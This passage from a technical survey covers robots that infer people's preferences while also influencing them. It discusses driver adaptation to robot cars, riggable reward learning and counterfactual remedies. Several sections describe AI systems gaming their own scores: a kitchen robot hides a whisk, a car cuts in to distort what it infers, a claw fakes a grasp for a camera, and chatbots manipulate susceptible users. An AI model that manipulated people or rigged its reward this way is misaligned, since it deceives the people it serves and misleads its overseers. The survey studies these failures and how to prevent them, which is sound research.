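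Gan and colleagues tilt the even split very slightly, so that a type-B poacher prefers to attack area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B by 0.005. But a type-A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2 as well, which is worth less to him than being honest. The ranger's average payoff rises to 0.2475. In general, the best such policy is hard to find or even approximate, but the problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise between strategies and restricts herself to policies under which the follower does best by being honest.

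A robot car could use a similar idea. Suppose again that half of all drivers have $c = 0.1$ and half have $c = 0.9$, so that a full merge earns 0.7 with the accommodating drivers and −0.1 with the assertive ones. Ignoring noise, a car that learns each driver's type and merges only in front of the accommodating ones earns 0.35 on average if all drivers are honest. A car that always merges without learning earns 0.30. If every accommodating driver feigns assertiveness, the learning car never merges and earns 0.

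Now let a fraction $f$ of the accommodating drivers feign, and let the car know this. When a driver doesn't slow down, the expected reward for merging anyway is

$$\frac{0.7 f - 0.1}{1 + f}$$

which is positive once $f$ exceeds 1/7. If more than one in seven feign, the car does best to merge regardless, and then feigning achieves nothing. The threat works only if drivers know that the car will act this way, and the car has to estimate $f$ from drivers who are trying to hide it. It also means that drivers who really are assertive get cut off because others have imitated them.

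*Deception Game* (2023) addresses safety. Its planner jointly accounts for where everyone is and how the robot's belief may change, so the robot can prepare for being wrong about someone.

A follower's deception can sometimes help the leader. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which a follower pretends to like mutual cooperation more than he does. The leader then feels safe enough to cooperate, and both lose 1 instead of 2. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, the leader's learning rule underestimates the follower's type, and a little manipulation happens to push the estimate towards the truth. The leader's regret falls by about 0.3%, then rises as the follower manipulates more.

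These results on deception are theorems, worked examples or simulations, and none measures how often drivers would actually try to mislead a robot car. A driver who meets a robot car for four seconds has little time to discover how it learns, but someone who passes the same fleet on the way to work every day has much more.

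## People who adapt to the robot over time

Suppose a commuter brakes for a robot car's nudge on Monday and holds speed for the same nudge on Friday. Even if the commuter is not feigning anything, there are at least three possible reasons:

- They have learned what they like. They had rarely let anyone in at that junction, and being stuck behind a slow car was worse than they expected.
- They have learned how the robot behaves. The car backed off twice during the week, so braking seems unnecessary.
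- They have come to want something else. After a week of cars cutting in, they care more about keeping their place than they did on Monday.

In the first two cases, the reward parameters θ are the same on both days. If the commuter was still learning what they like, Friday's behaviour is the better evidence about θ. If they were learning about the robot, θ can't be inferred from either day's behaviour without knowing what they expected the car to do. In the third case, θ has changed, and each day's behaviour is evidence about that day's θ.

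A car that records only whether the driver braked cannot tell these cases apart, but other observations could help:

| Observation | Learned what they like | Learned how the robot behaves | Wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they treat human drivers | Changes too | Stays the same | Changes too |
| The fleet stops backing off, and they notice | No effect | They brake again | No effect |
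| Choices between outcomes they already knew well | Stay the same | Stay the same | May change |

The tests are imperfect. A driver may wrongly expect human drivers to back off as the robot does, and someone using the test in the first row would then mistake a belief about robots for a preference. Practice also changes how people drive, even when their preferences and expectations stay the same.

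### What a nudge does to the next encounter

The earlier example of a provocative nudge showed that a car can correctly infer what a driver was like before the nudge but miss how the nudge changed them. This error matters more if the car meets the same driver again. Suppose that each nudge permanently turns 30% of yielding drivers assertive, whether or not they brake. After one nudge and one brake, the probability that the driver will be yielding at the next meeting is 0.57, and the probability that they will brake for a second nudge is 0.60. If nudges didn't change drivers, these probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.77.

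The gap grows as the car gathers more evidence. If a driver has braked for all three of the car's nudges, a car that treats drivers as fixed estimates a 99% chance that this driver will yield next time. The correct figure is 61%, and it would never rise above 62% however many more times the driver braked, because each nudge that provides evidence of a yielding driver may also make that driver assertive. Across the population, 55% of drivers brake for their first nudge, 37% for their third and 21% for their tenth.

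All three reasons could produce these numbers, but they call for different responses. If drivers have learned that the car backs off, it can win back their cooperation by backing off less. If they have learned that they dislike being held up, backing off less would only hold them up more often.

### People who are still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps somebody who doesn't yet know their own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, and the robot, which sees the requests but never the rewards, decides which option to carry out. The person then receives the reward.

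If a person already knows what they like and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can pick whatever they have requested most often. This rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose somebody knows that tea is worth 0.5 to them and has never tried the robot's coffee, which is worth 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Their first coffee is worth 0, so they go back to requesting tea. Tea soon becomes their most frequent request, the robot brings nothing else, and neither of them learns that coffee is worth 0.8 on average. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot can get stuck in this way.

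The robot can solve this problem by occasionally serving each option, less often over time, and otherwise following the most frequent request. The average loss per round then goes to zero if the person most often requests the option with the best average so far. The robot influences the person's beliefs about their own tastes, which makes their later requests better evidence of θ.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist five kinds of learner in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

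| How the simulated person learns | Robot models this learning correctly | Robot assumes a noisily optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they know little about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

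A person who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one does badly alone, but the robot can infer from each request whether the last result was good. With help, this person lost 3.5 units of reward compared with always having the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unaided learner. How easily the robot can read a person can therefore matter more than how well that person learns. The robot also needs the right model of how the person learns. When the person usually picked the option with the best average so far, the robot's help was harmful if it assumed any of the other models the team tried.

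A person who is still learning can reveal preferences that an expert's behaviour hides. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons, one that usually delivers an apple and one that usually delivers a banana. If both buttons instead deliver each fruit half the time, an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A novice who presses a button, gets an apple and presses it again probably likes apples. If the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, a noisily rational novice with β = 1 repeats the choice with probability 0.73 after a fruit they like and 0.27 after one they don't. One repetition after an apple therefore raises the probability that they prefer apples from 0.5 to 0.73.

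The robot's estimator has to account for whether the person is still learning. Giles and Chan simulated demonstrators moving around a 5 × 5 grid, with 25 possible reward functions. When the estimator wrongly treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, the probability it gave to the true reward function after 181 demonstrations was barely above the initial 4%. Errors in the details of the learning rule usually affected the estimate much less. These results support the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record their demonstrations, although this discards the evidence about their preferences in how they learned.

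Both papers use simulated people who follow simple learning rules. Neither shows which rule real people follow, and the table above suggests that a robot could do harm by guessing the rule.

### Learning how people learn

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, try to estimate the learning rule from data. They give the person an internal model $\psi$, which may hold beliefs about how the robot moves, a goal or a set of reward weights. The person acts noisily rationally on the current $\psi$, and experience then changes it:

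$$\psi^{t+1} = f\big(\psi^0, x^{0:t+1}, u_H^{0:t}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the learning rule. Nobody can record $\psi$, so Tian and colleagues search for the $f$ and the starting point $\psi^0$ that make novices' recorded actions most probable. Each change in $\psi$ changes the person's whole plan, which would normally require solving a new planning problem at every step. They avoid this by approximating the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's actions. They represent $f$ with a transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences well.

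With $f$ in hand, the robot can plan its effect on the person. In their experiments, the arm executes an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's, $u = \tfrac12 u_R + \tfrac12 u_H$. A robot that teaches people how the arm moves maximises

$$r_R = -\lVert \psi - \psi^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where $\psi^*$ describes how the arm really moves. The first term penalises the person's misunderstanding and the second penalises interference, so the robot has a reason to intervene early and then withdraw.

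The team fitted $f$ to recordings of 12 people who steered a robot arm with hand gestures. Ten others then guided the arm around four points while it drifted to one side. Each person did this once with a teaching robot and once without, and the drift direction differed between the two. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the drift. People gave commands that were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot (p = 0.001), but they did not feel they performed better or understood the arm better. Each attempt lasted about a minute, and the robot added its own commands throughout, so the study does not show how well people would have steered alone afterwards.

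The same method can change what people want. In one simulation, a person wanted to move the arm straight towards a cup, while the robot's reward weights favoured approaching from above, which works better. When the robot planned with the learning rule, it pushed hard at first, and the person's reward weights moved towards its own. When it treated the person's preference as fixed, it did not push hard enough to change it, and eventually just carried out the person's commands.

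The simulated person's update rule in this case used only the executed motion, half of it the robot's, as evidence of the right weights, so the person did not discover that straight approaches fail. This looks more like a robot changing somebody's preferences than somebody learning what they like. Tian and colleagues point out that one could also view the person's reward as fixed and only their subgoals as changing. The equations do not show which description is correct, because a single vector $\psi$ can stand for any of the three reasons.

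Flexibility has another drawback. If people are short-sighted but the model assumes they plan ahead, the transformer will distort $\psi$ to compensate. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot could then influence people in unintended ways.

### Strategies that shift between encounters

A robot can also predict how somebody will change without working out why. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, summarise a partner's behaviour in a short list of numbers $z$, the hidden strategy. It stays constant during encounter $i$ and then changes in response to what happened:

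$$z^{i+1} \sim f\big(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i\big)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is the robot's record of states, actions and rewards in that encounter. One neural network uses the last record to predict the next $z$, and a second uses that $z$ to predict what the robot will experience. Training adjusts both networks to make the actual experience as probable as possible, so nobody has to label the strategies. The robot learns to maximise its reward over many encounters, so it may accept a lower reward in one encounter to lead the person to a strategy that earns it more in later ones.

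Xie and colleagues tested this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked a shot. A standard learning algorithm learned to guard half the table and stopped 44% of shots, while the new method stopped 91%. When the blocker earned a bonus for saves on the left, the new method got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, compared with about a third for a version that planned only one encounter ahead.

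The results with people were weaker. Against one expert player who followed the same rule as the striker, the version that planned one encounter ahead blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard algorithm blocked 18. Xie and colleagues had also meant to test the version that influences its opponent, but it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when people's shots were less precise.

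Later methods deal with partners who are harder to predict. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) adds a reward for keeping the partner's strategy steady. Parekh, Habibian and Losey, in *RILI* (2022), allow the rule $f$ to change from one partner to another or over time. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes this approach at greater length. In the *RILI* user study, a robot pushed blocks across a table and a person built a tower from them, 35 times in a row. With *RILI*, the robot's reward settled at a higher level than with the method that keeps strategies steady. But the researchers had assigned each participant one of three rules for changing strategy, so the study tested how fast a robot learns such a rule, not how people adapt on their own.

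None of these methods recovers the person's preferences, θ. A $z$ that means "will hold speed" predicts the same behaviour whether the driver dislikes braking or expects the robot car to retreat. Predicting behaviour is enough for a robot that only has to block shots, but it provides an assistive robot with little information about what would help.

### Influence that wears off

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* first reported an experiment designed to let people adapt freely. An autonomous car used the leader-follower planner to slow people down on a simulated highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, 12 times each. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except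 at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The ten drivers got significantly further along the road by the last encounter in all three settings.

The most likely explanation is that participants learned how the robot car behaves. The experimenters had largely fixed what participants wanted by showing them a score that rewarded progress and penalised collisions, and participants had already practised without the robot until they reached expert-level scores. They may also have discovered that a simulated crash doesn't bother them much. The robot car's reward counted only slowing the driver and avoiding collisions, so people had a strong reason to find a way around it. A robot car that only needed to change lanes might keep its influence for longer.

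In the framework that Sagheb and colleagues built on this result, the person's hidden state has a fast part and a slow part:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The person's current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively, determines the person's action $a_H$ in state $s$. The vector $\phi$ contains the rules by which the person changes strategy, and the robot's actions $a_R$ can change those rules too. In one simulation, drivers stopped following and began to lead if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, they went back to following.

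The robot keeps a belief over $z$ and $\phi$ and plans how its actions will change both. If $\phi$ never changes and the robot assumes it will know the hidden state at the next step, the framework reduces to methods like that of Xie and colleagues. The leader-follower planner is the case in which $z$ is the robot's announced plan and there is no $\phi$.

A full solution is rarely practical, so Sagheb and colleagues first tested a shortcut with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. In this version, $\phi$ is the person's belief about the drone's reward, and the drone gets a bonus for keeping that belief uncertain, which in practice meant switching at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. This drone spent significantly less time backing up than a leader-follower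 drone, which always gave way at the same distance. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.09).

The second study used a near-exact solution. Twenty people drove beside an autonomous car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three controllers: the leader-follower planner, the same planner with random noise in its controls, and the full framework. All three slowed people down at first. Over the whole study, drivers made significantly less progress against the full framework than against either alternative, and the full framework had the fewest collisions at the intersection. Participants found it the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their driving the most. The noisy planner's poorer results suggest that the advantage did not come from randomness alone. But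 the main tests treated repeated encounters with the same 20 people as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Both successful controllers were hard for people to anticipate, which makes preferences harder to infer. Suppose that in the one-dimensional merge, a driver with $c = 0.5$ has to choose a speed before seeing how far the car will come in. If the car comes 0.3 or 0.9 of the way in, equally often, the driver prepares for the average of 0.6 and slows to 0.7. An estimator that assumes the driver knew the car's plan infers $c = 1$ from the small intrusions and $c = 0.33$ from the large ones. Fitted to both, it infers $c = 0.40$, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. A robot whose plans are hard to anticipate would have to infer what the driver expected as well as what the driver wants.

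### Influence and trust

Mun and colleagues set out to measure what unpredictability costs the person. Their BAIT controller tracks a driver's belief $\phi$ about the robot, from 0 for "assertive" to 1 for "defensive", and scores each candidate plan by its expected effect on that belief:

$$C = m\,C_{\text{infl}} + (1 - m)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

$$C_{\text{infl}} = 0.8\,\big(1 - H(\phi)\big)^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2 \qquad\qquad C_{\text{trust}} = 0.9\,H(\phi)^2 + 0.1\,(1 - \phi)^2$$

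$H(\phi)$ is the entropy of the driver's belief about whether the robot will yield. With $m = 1$, the cost is 0.05 when the driver is completely unsure, 0.8 when the driver is sure the robot is assertive, and 1 when the driver is sure it is defensive. With $m = 0$, the costs in those three cases are about 0.93, 0.1 and 0. The robot's main choice is therefore whether to keep the driver unsure whether it will yield. In either mode, the planner heavily penalises plans whose predicted task cost, which includes collisions, is too high.

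The adaptive version switches between the two modes from one encounter to the next. It uses influence mode when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when the driver seems too sure that the robot will yield. Otherwise, it uses trust mode. Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each version and rated the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

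| | Trust mode only | Influence mode only | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Could anticipate the robot | 6 | – | 4 |

With the trust-only robot, drivers made more progress as the encounters went on, which again suggests that people take advantage of a robot once they learn that it gives way. The adaptive robot reduced the conflict between influence and trust but did not remove it. It held drivers back about as well as the influence-only robot and earned significantly more trust, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. People were also significantly less comfortable with it than with the trust-only robot.

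Mun and colleagues also simulated a robot that was predictable but assertive. It did no better than the trust-only robot, and they conclude that predictability matters more for influence than whether drivers think the robot is assertive. But they programmed their simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure, so the simulation was almost certain to produce this result. A test with people would be valuable, because a robot that openly insists on its turn might keep its influence while remaining predictable.

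Their estimates of what real drivers believed need similar care. A driver's belief affects the driving only through the driver's weights on progress and safety, so many combinations of belief and weights fit the same driving. The team got reference values for the beliefs by fitting them to the recordings, using the model's own assumptions about how beliefs and weights are related. The tracker's low error against these values therefore shows that it agrees with the model, not that it correctly estimates what the drivers believed. The participants' own ratings of how well they could anticipate the robot are more direct evidence.

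### From the simulator to the street

The studies with people took place in simulators and laboratories. Mun and colleagues also demonstrated their controller on a real vehicle, which merged in front of a human-driven one ten times, but they did not study how drivers change. A commuter in a city with robotaxis meets them irregularly over months, among many human drivers, and risks damaging a real car. Adaptation might be slower there because each encounter is brief, or faster because drivers hear from others how the cars behave.

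Researchers could separate the three reasons on public roads by measuring how much room the same drivers leave for robotaxis and for human-driven cars, before and after a robotaxi service arrives. They could also measure it again after a software update that makes the robotaxis less willing to give way. Drivers who had been exploiting the old behaviour should start making room again within a few weeks, while those who had come to dislike letting anyone in would not change.

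## When the robot can steer what it learns

A robot whose actions distort the evidence about θ may end up with a wrong estimate. If its designers score it by how well it satisfies the preferences it has inferred, some wrong estimates lead to a higher score than the right one. Suppose a kitchen robot has to find out whether someone wants toast or a soufflé. Its toast is good, but its soufflés usually collapse. If it hides the whisk and puts out the bread, the person will probably reach for the bread. The robot can then infer a preference for toast and satisfy it, which gives it a higher score than learning that the person wanted a soufflé and serving a collapsed one.

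The robot's score depends on both which preferences it infers and how well it serves them, so a search for higher scores can find actions that change the inference, even if the robot has no intention to deceive.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. After $n$ steps, the agent has a complete history $h_n$ of its actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that turns such a history into probabilities for reward functions, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The agent also has a prior $\xi$ over environments $\mu$, where an environment determines what the agent will observe after each action. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

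$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The policy affects the history, and the history determines both which reward function the agent adopts and how much reward it gets.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. Formally, from any partial history $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

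is the same for every $\pi$. Otherwise, the process is **riggable**. A process is **uninfluenceable** if the agent learns about its reward only by learning facts about its environment. There must then be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because looking for facts does not change, on average, what the agent expects them to be.

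Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 to a child who has adopted that career, and being a doctor brings a reward of 1 to a child who has adopted that one. The same rule for learning falls into a different class depending on what the child believes beforehand:

| The child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
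|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

With the first prior, the career the parents favour is fixed, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. With the third, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career, and the child asks the mother.

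With the second prior, the child cannot make "banker" more likely, but no fact about the parents determines the right career. Suppose the environment is one in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears the mother's answer becomes certain that "banker" is right, so this environment would have to imply "banker". A child who hears the father's answer becomes equally certain of "doctor", so the same environment would also have to imply "doctor". No rule $\eta$ can make one environment imply both careers.

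Riggable learning can make an agent act against every reward function it might adopt. Suppose that, with the third prior, asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child adopts. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking the mother is the worse choice under either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that plans optimally never makes such a choice if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

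### Unriggable learning can still go wrong

An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. After heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins. After tails it plays black and earns 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

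Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every history, so an agent would behave identically under either. However, the equivalent process may need different environments and odd reward functions. For the child with the second prior, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent reward function is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the rewards for a banker and a doctor. If they would disagree, it is the average of $R_B$ and $R_D$. These functions give the correct expected reward function after each answer, but neither parent recommended them.

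*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that the equivalence is also fragile. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she will say "banker" from 0.5 to 0.8. Asking her now has an expected reward of 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking the father, so the process becomes riggable. If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations about both answers equally.

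An uninfluenceable learning process can still produce a bad reward. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay introducing the paper, imagines an agent whose reward is fixed as the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence which reward it learns, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

### The counterfactual remedy on a grid

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable if the agent adopts the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told to maximise what they would have written if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For a default policy $\pi_0$, the rule is

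$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

Armstrong and colleagues tested it by turning the career example into a small grid. Money lies just north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope just south. Collecting the money earns 10 for a banker, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 for a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a probability of 1/2. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it treats the answer she would give as correct, even if it never asks her. The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, using ordinary Q-learning.

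| The agent's prior | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
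| The parents agree | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its learning process gives it credit only for asking. In the second row, it avoids a question for the same reason, since half of the banker's reward still counts as long as nobody has told it to be a doctor.

The third row is weaker evidence for the counterfactual method. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose a default policy that asks her. If they had chosen one that asks the father, the standard agent would have been right every time.

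An agent that must be certain before it accepts an answer still has an incentive to avoid inconvenient answers. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI asks two guards, one of whom always lies, whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI must accept an answer once it is sure which guard is truthful, and it expects the answer that is harder to satisfy, it can delay becoming sure.

### Why a correct Bayesian robot cannot rig its belief

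A robot that infers a fixed θ with a correct response model is in the position of the child whose parents agree. The person's preferences are a fact about the environment, and the robot's actions only affect how much it finds out. Averaging the updated belief over the reactions the robot expects gives back the belief it started with:

$$\sum_{u_H} P(u_H \mid u_R)\, b'(\theta) = \sum_{u_H} b(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid u_R, \theta) = b(\theta)$$

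In the merge example, the car's belief in "yielding" rises to 0.82 if the driver brakes for a nudge and falls to 0.11 if the driver doesn't. The average is $0.55 \times 0.82 + 0.45 \times 0.11 \approx 0.5$, the same as before the nudge. Probing works because it spreads out the possible beliefs, but it cannot push their average towards "yielding".

This result depends on both assumptions. If the car's actions change θ, the car's belief about the driver's later preferences can shift on average even with a correct model. If the response model is wrong, the belief can shift on average even if θ stays the same.

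### Compliance mistaken for preference

Suppose that instead of nudging, the car cuts in so sharply that 95% of all drivers brake, whichever type they are. Braking now reveals nothing, and the belief should stay at 0.5. But suppose the car's software interprets the reaction with the probabilities for a gentle nudge. Its average belief in "yielding" becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.82 + 0.05 \times 0.11 \approx 0.78$$

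The car has wrongly inferred a preference from the driver's compliance. The numbers here are illustrative. More data would make the error worse. If the car cuts in on the same driver three times, and the reactions are independent, there is a 0.86 probability that the driver brakes every time. If that happens, the car assigns a 99% probability to the driver being happy to yield.

One way to describe the error is that the car is wrong about the driver's options. After the car cuts in sharply, the driver can only brake or risk a crash, but the car interprets the braking as a free choice between making room and carrying on. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such errors. In the most extreme case, a robot mistakes the best feedback a person could have given for the worst, and updates towards the opposite of what the person wants.

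Suppose the car's designers want it to be considerate, so they score a merge as +1 in front of a yielding driver, who does not mind, and −1 in front of an assertive one, who does. Staying out scores 0. In the assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the robot receives the person's actual reward, so it gains nothing from a false belief. A real car cannot observe the driver's type, so its software has to compute the score from its final belief $b$ that the driver is yielding. A merge is then worth $2b - 1$, which gives the car a reason to prefer a higher $b$. The car completes the merge if the driver brakes and otherwise stays out.

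| The car's first move | Average score the software computes | Average score from the drivers' true types |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle nudge | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Hard cut-in | 0.60 | 0 |

The car does much better by its own score when it forces drivers to brake, but it then merges in front of equal numbers of drivers who mind and drivers who don't.

### Which robots would exploit the error

A car that plans with the same wrong model has no reason to seek this gain. It expects drivers to react to a cut-in as they do to a nudge, so it predicts a score of 0.35 for both. It may still cut in to save time and then misread the driver, but it does not cut in to cause the misreading. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, whether a learning process is riggable depends on the agent's prior, and under this car's prior, its learning is unriggable.

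A car trained by trial and error doesn't need a model of why one manoeuvre yields more reward than another. It tries both, receives an average reward of 0.35 for nudging and 0.60 for cutting in, and learns to cut in.

A car can also plan the exploit if one part of its software predicts reactions and another interprets them. If a predictor like the one in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* correctly forecasts that 95% of drivers will brake, but a separate module still interprets braking with the nudge probabilities, the planner can calculate that cutting in will earn 0.60. Improving only the predictor would then make the car's behaviour worse. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) also combines a module that infers drivers' internal states with one that predicts their paths. A design like this would be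 at risk of the same exploit if the car's reward depended on the states it inferred.

Nobody seems to have shown a robot car doing this, but trial and error has produced similar behavior in other systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a simulated claw that people judged from a single camera angle. The claw learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. The chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

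Not every learner exploits such an opportunity. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, and revealed if the training method can lead the learner to that behaviour. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Programs trained with population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, often did.

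Companies developing robot cars could reveal the incentive in the same way. Even if each version of the software learned only from immediate results, engineers who kept the highest-scoring versions would tend to select those that made drivers seem willing to yield. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

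### Learning before acting

The most direct remedy is offline learning, because a robot cannot steer an estimate that was finished before it acted. Krueger and colleagues call this approach common but potentially brittle, because a later change to the training method can reveal the incentive to steer. Retraining a fleet on its own logs could reveal it, for example, if engineers also scored the fleet by the newly learned preferences.

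A less restrictive version lets the robot keep learning but has it plan as though its current estimate will never change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to influence its future reward function. In the merge example, the car's belief is 0.5, so it values a merge at 0 however the driver reacts. It therefore calculates no gain from cutting in, but also none from nudging, so it misses the 0.35 it could have gained by finding out which drivers mind. It may also start on one plan and undo it when its estimate changes.

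### Learning from what would have happened

For the merging car, the counterfactual remedy is to estimate what the driver would have revealed if the car had followed a default policy. If the default is a gentle nudge, the driver's braking for a hard cut-in is no evidence of how they would have reacted to the nudge, so the belief stays at 0.5. Designers have to choose the default carefully, since some defaults, such as keeping to the lane, would reveal nothing about the driver.

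Some driving software already makes counterfactual predictions. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what another driver would do if the robot car were absent and attributes any difference to the car. This measures the car's influence on the driver's actions. Engineers would still need a response model to infer a preference from the counterfactual action, but the model would have to be right only for the default manoeuvre, which they can study in advance.

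The remedy can also make a robot ignore people. Suppose a passenger sees the car cut in and tells it never to do that again. If the car had only nudged, the passenger would have said nothing, so a strictly counterfactual learner may disregard the instruction. Everitt and colleagues list this among the method's drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related conflict, that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle much of it in advance, when they know least about how the robot will behave.

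### Better response models

If the car's response model predicted that nearly everyone brakes for a hard cut-in, the car would not mistake the braking for a preference. In simulations that included a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A better response model therefore helps even a robot that cannot exploit the model's errors.

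How accurate the model has to be depends on where its errors are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a huge error in θ. Their proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at precisely the recorded actions. Under a stronger condition, that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of θ, with curvature of at least $c$, they prove a reassuring bound:

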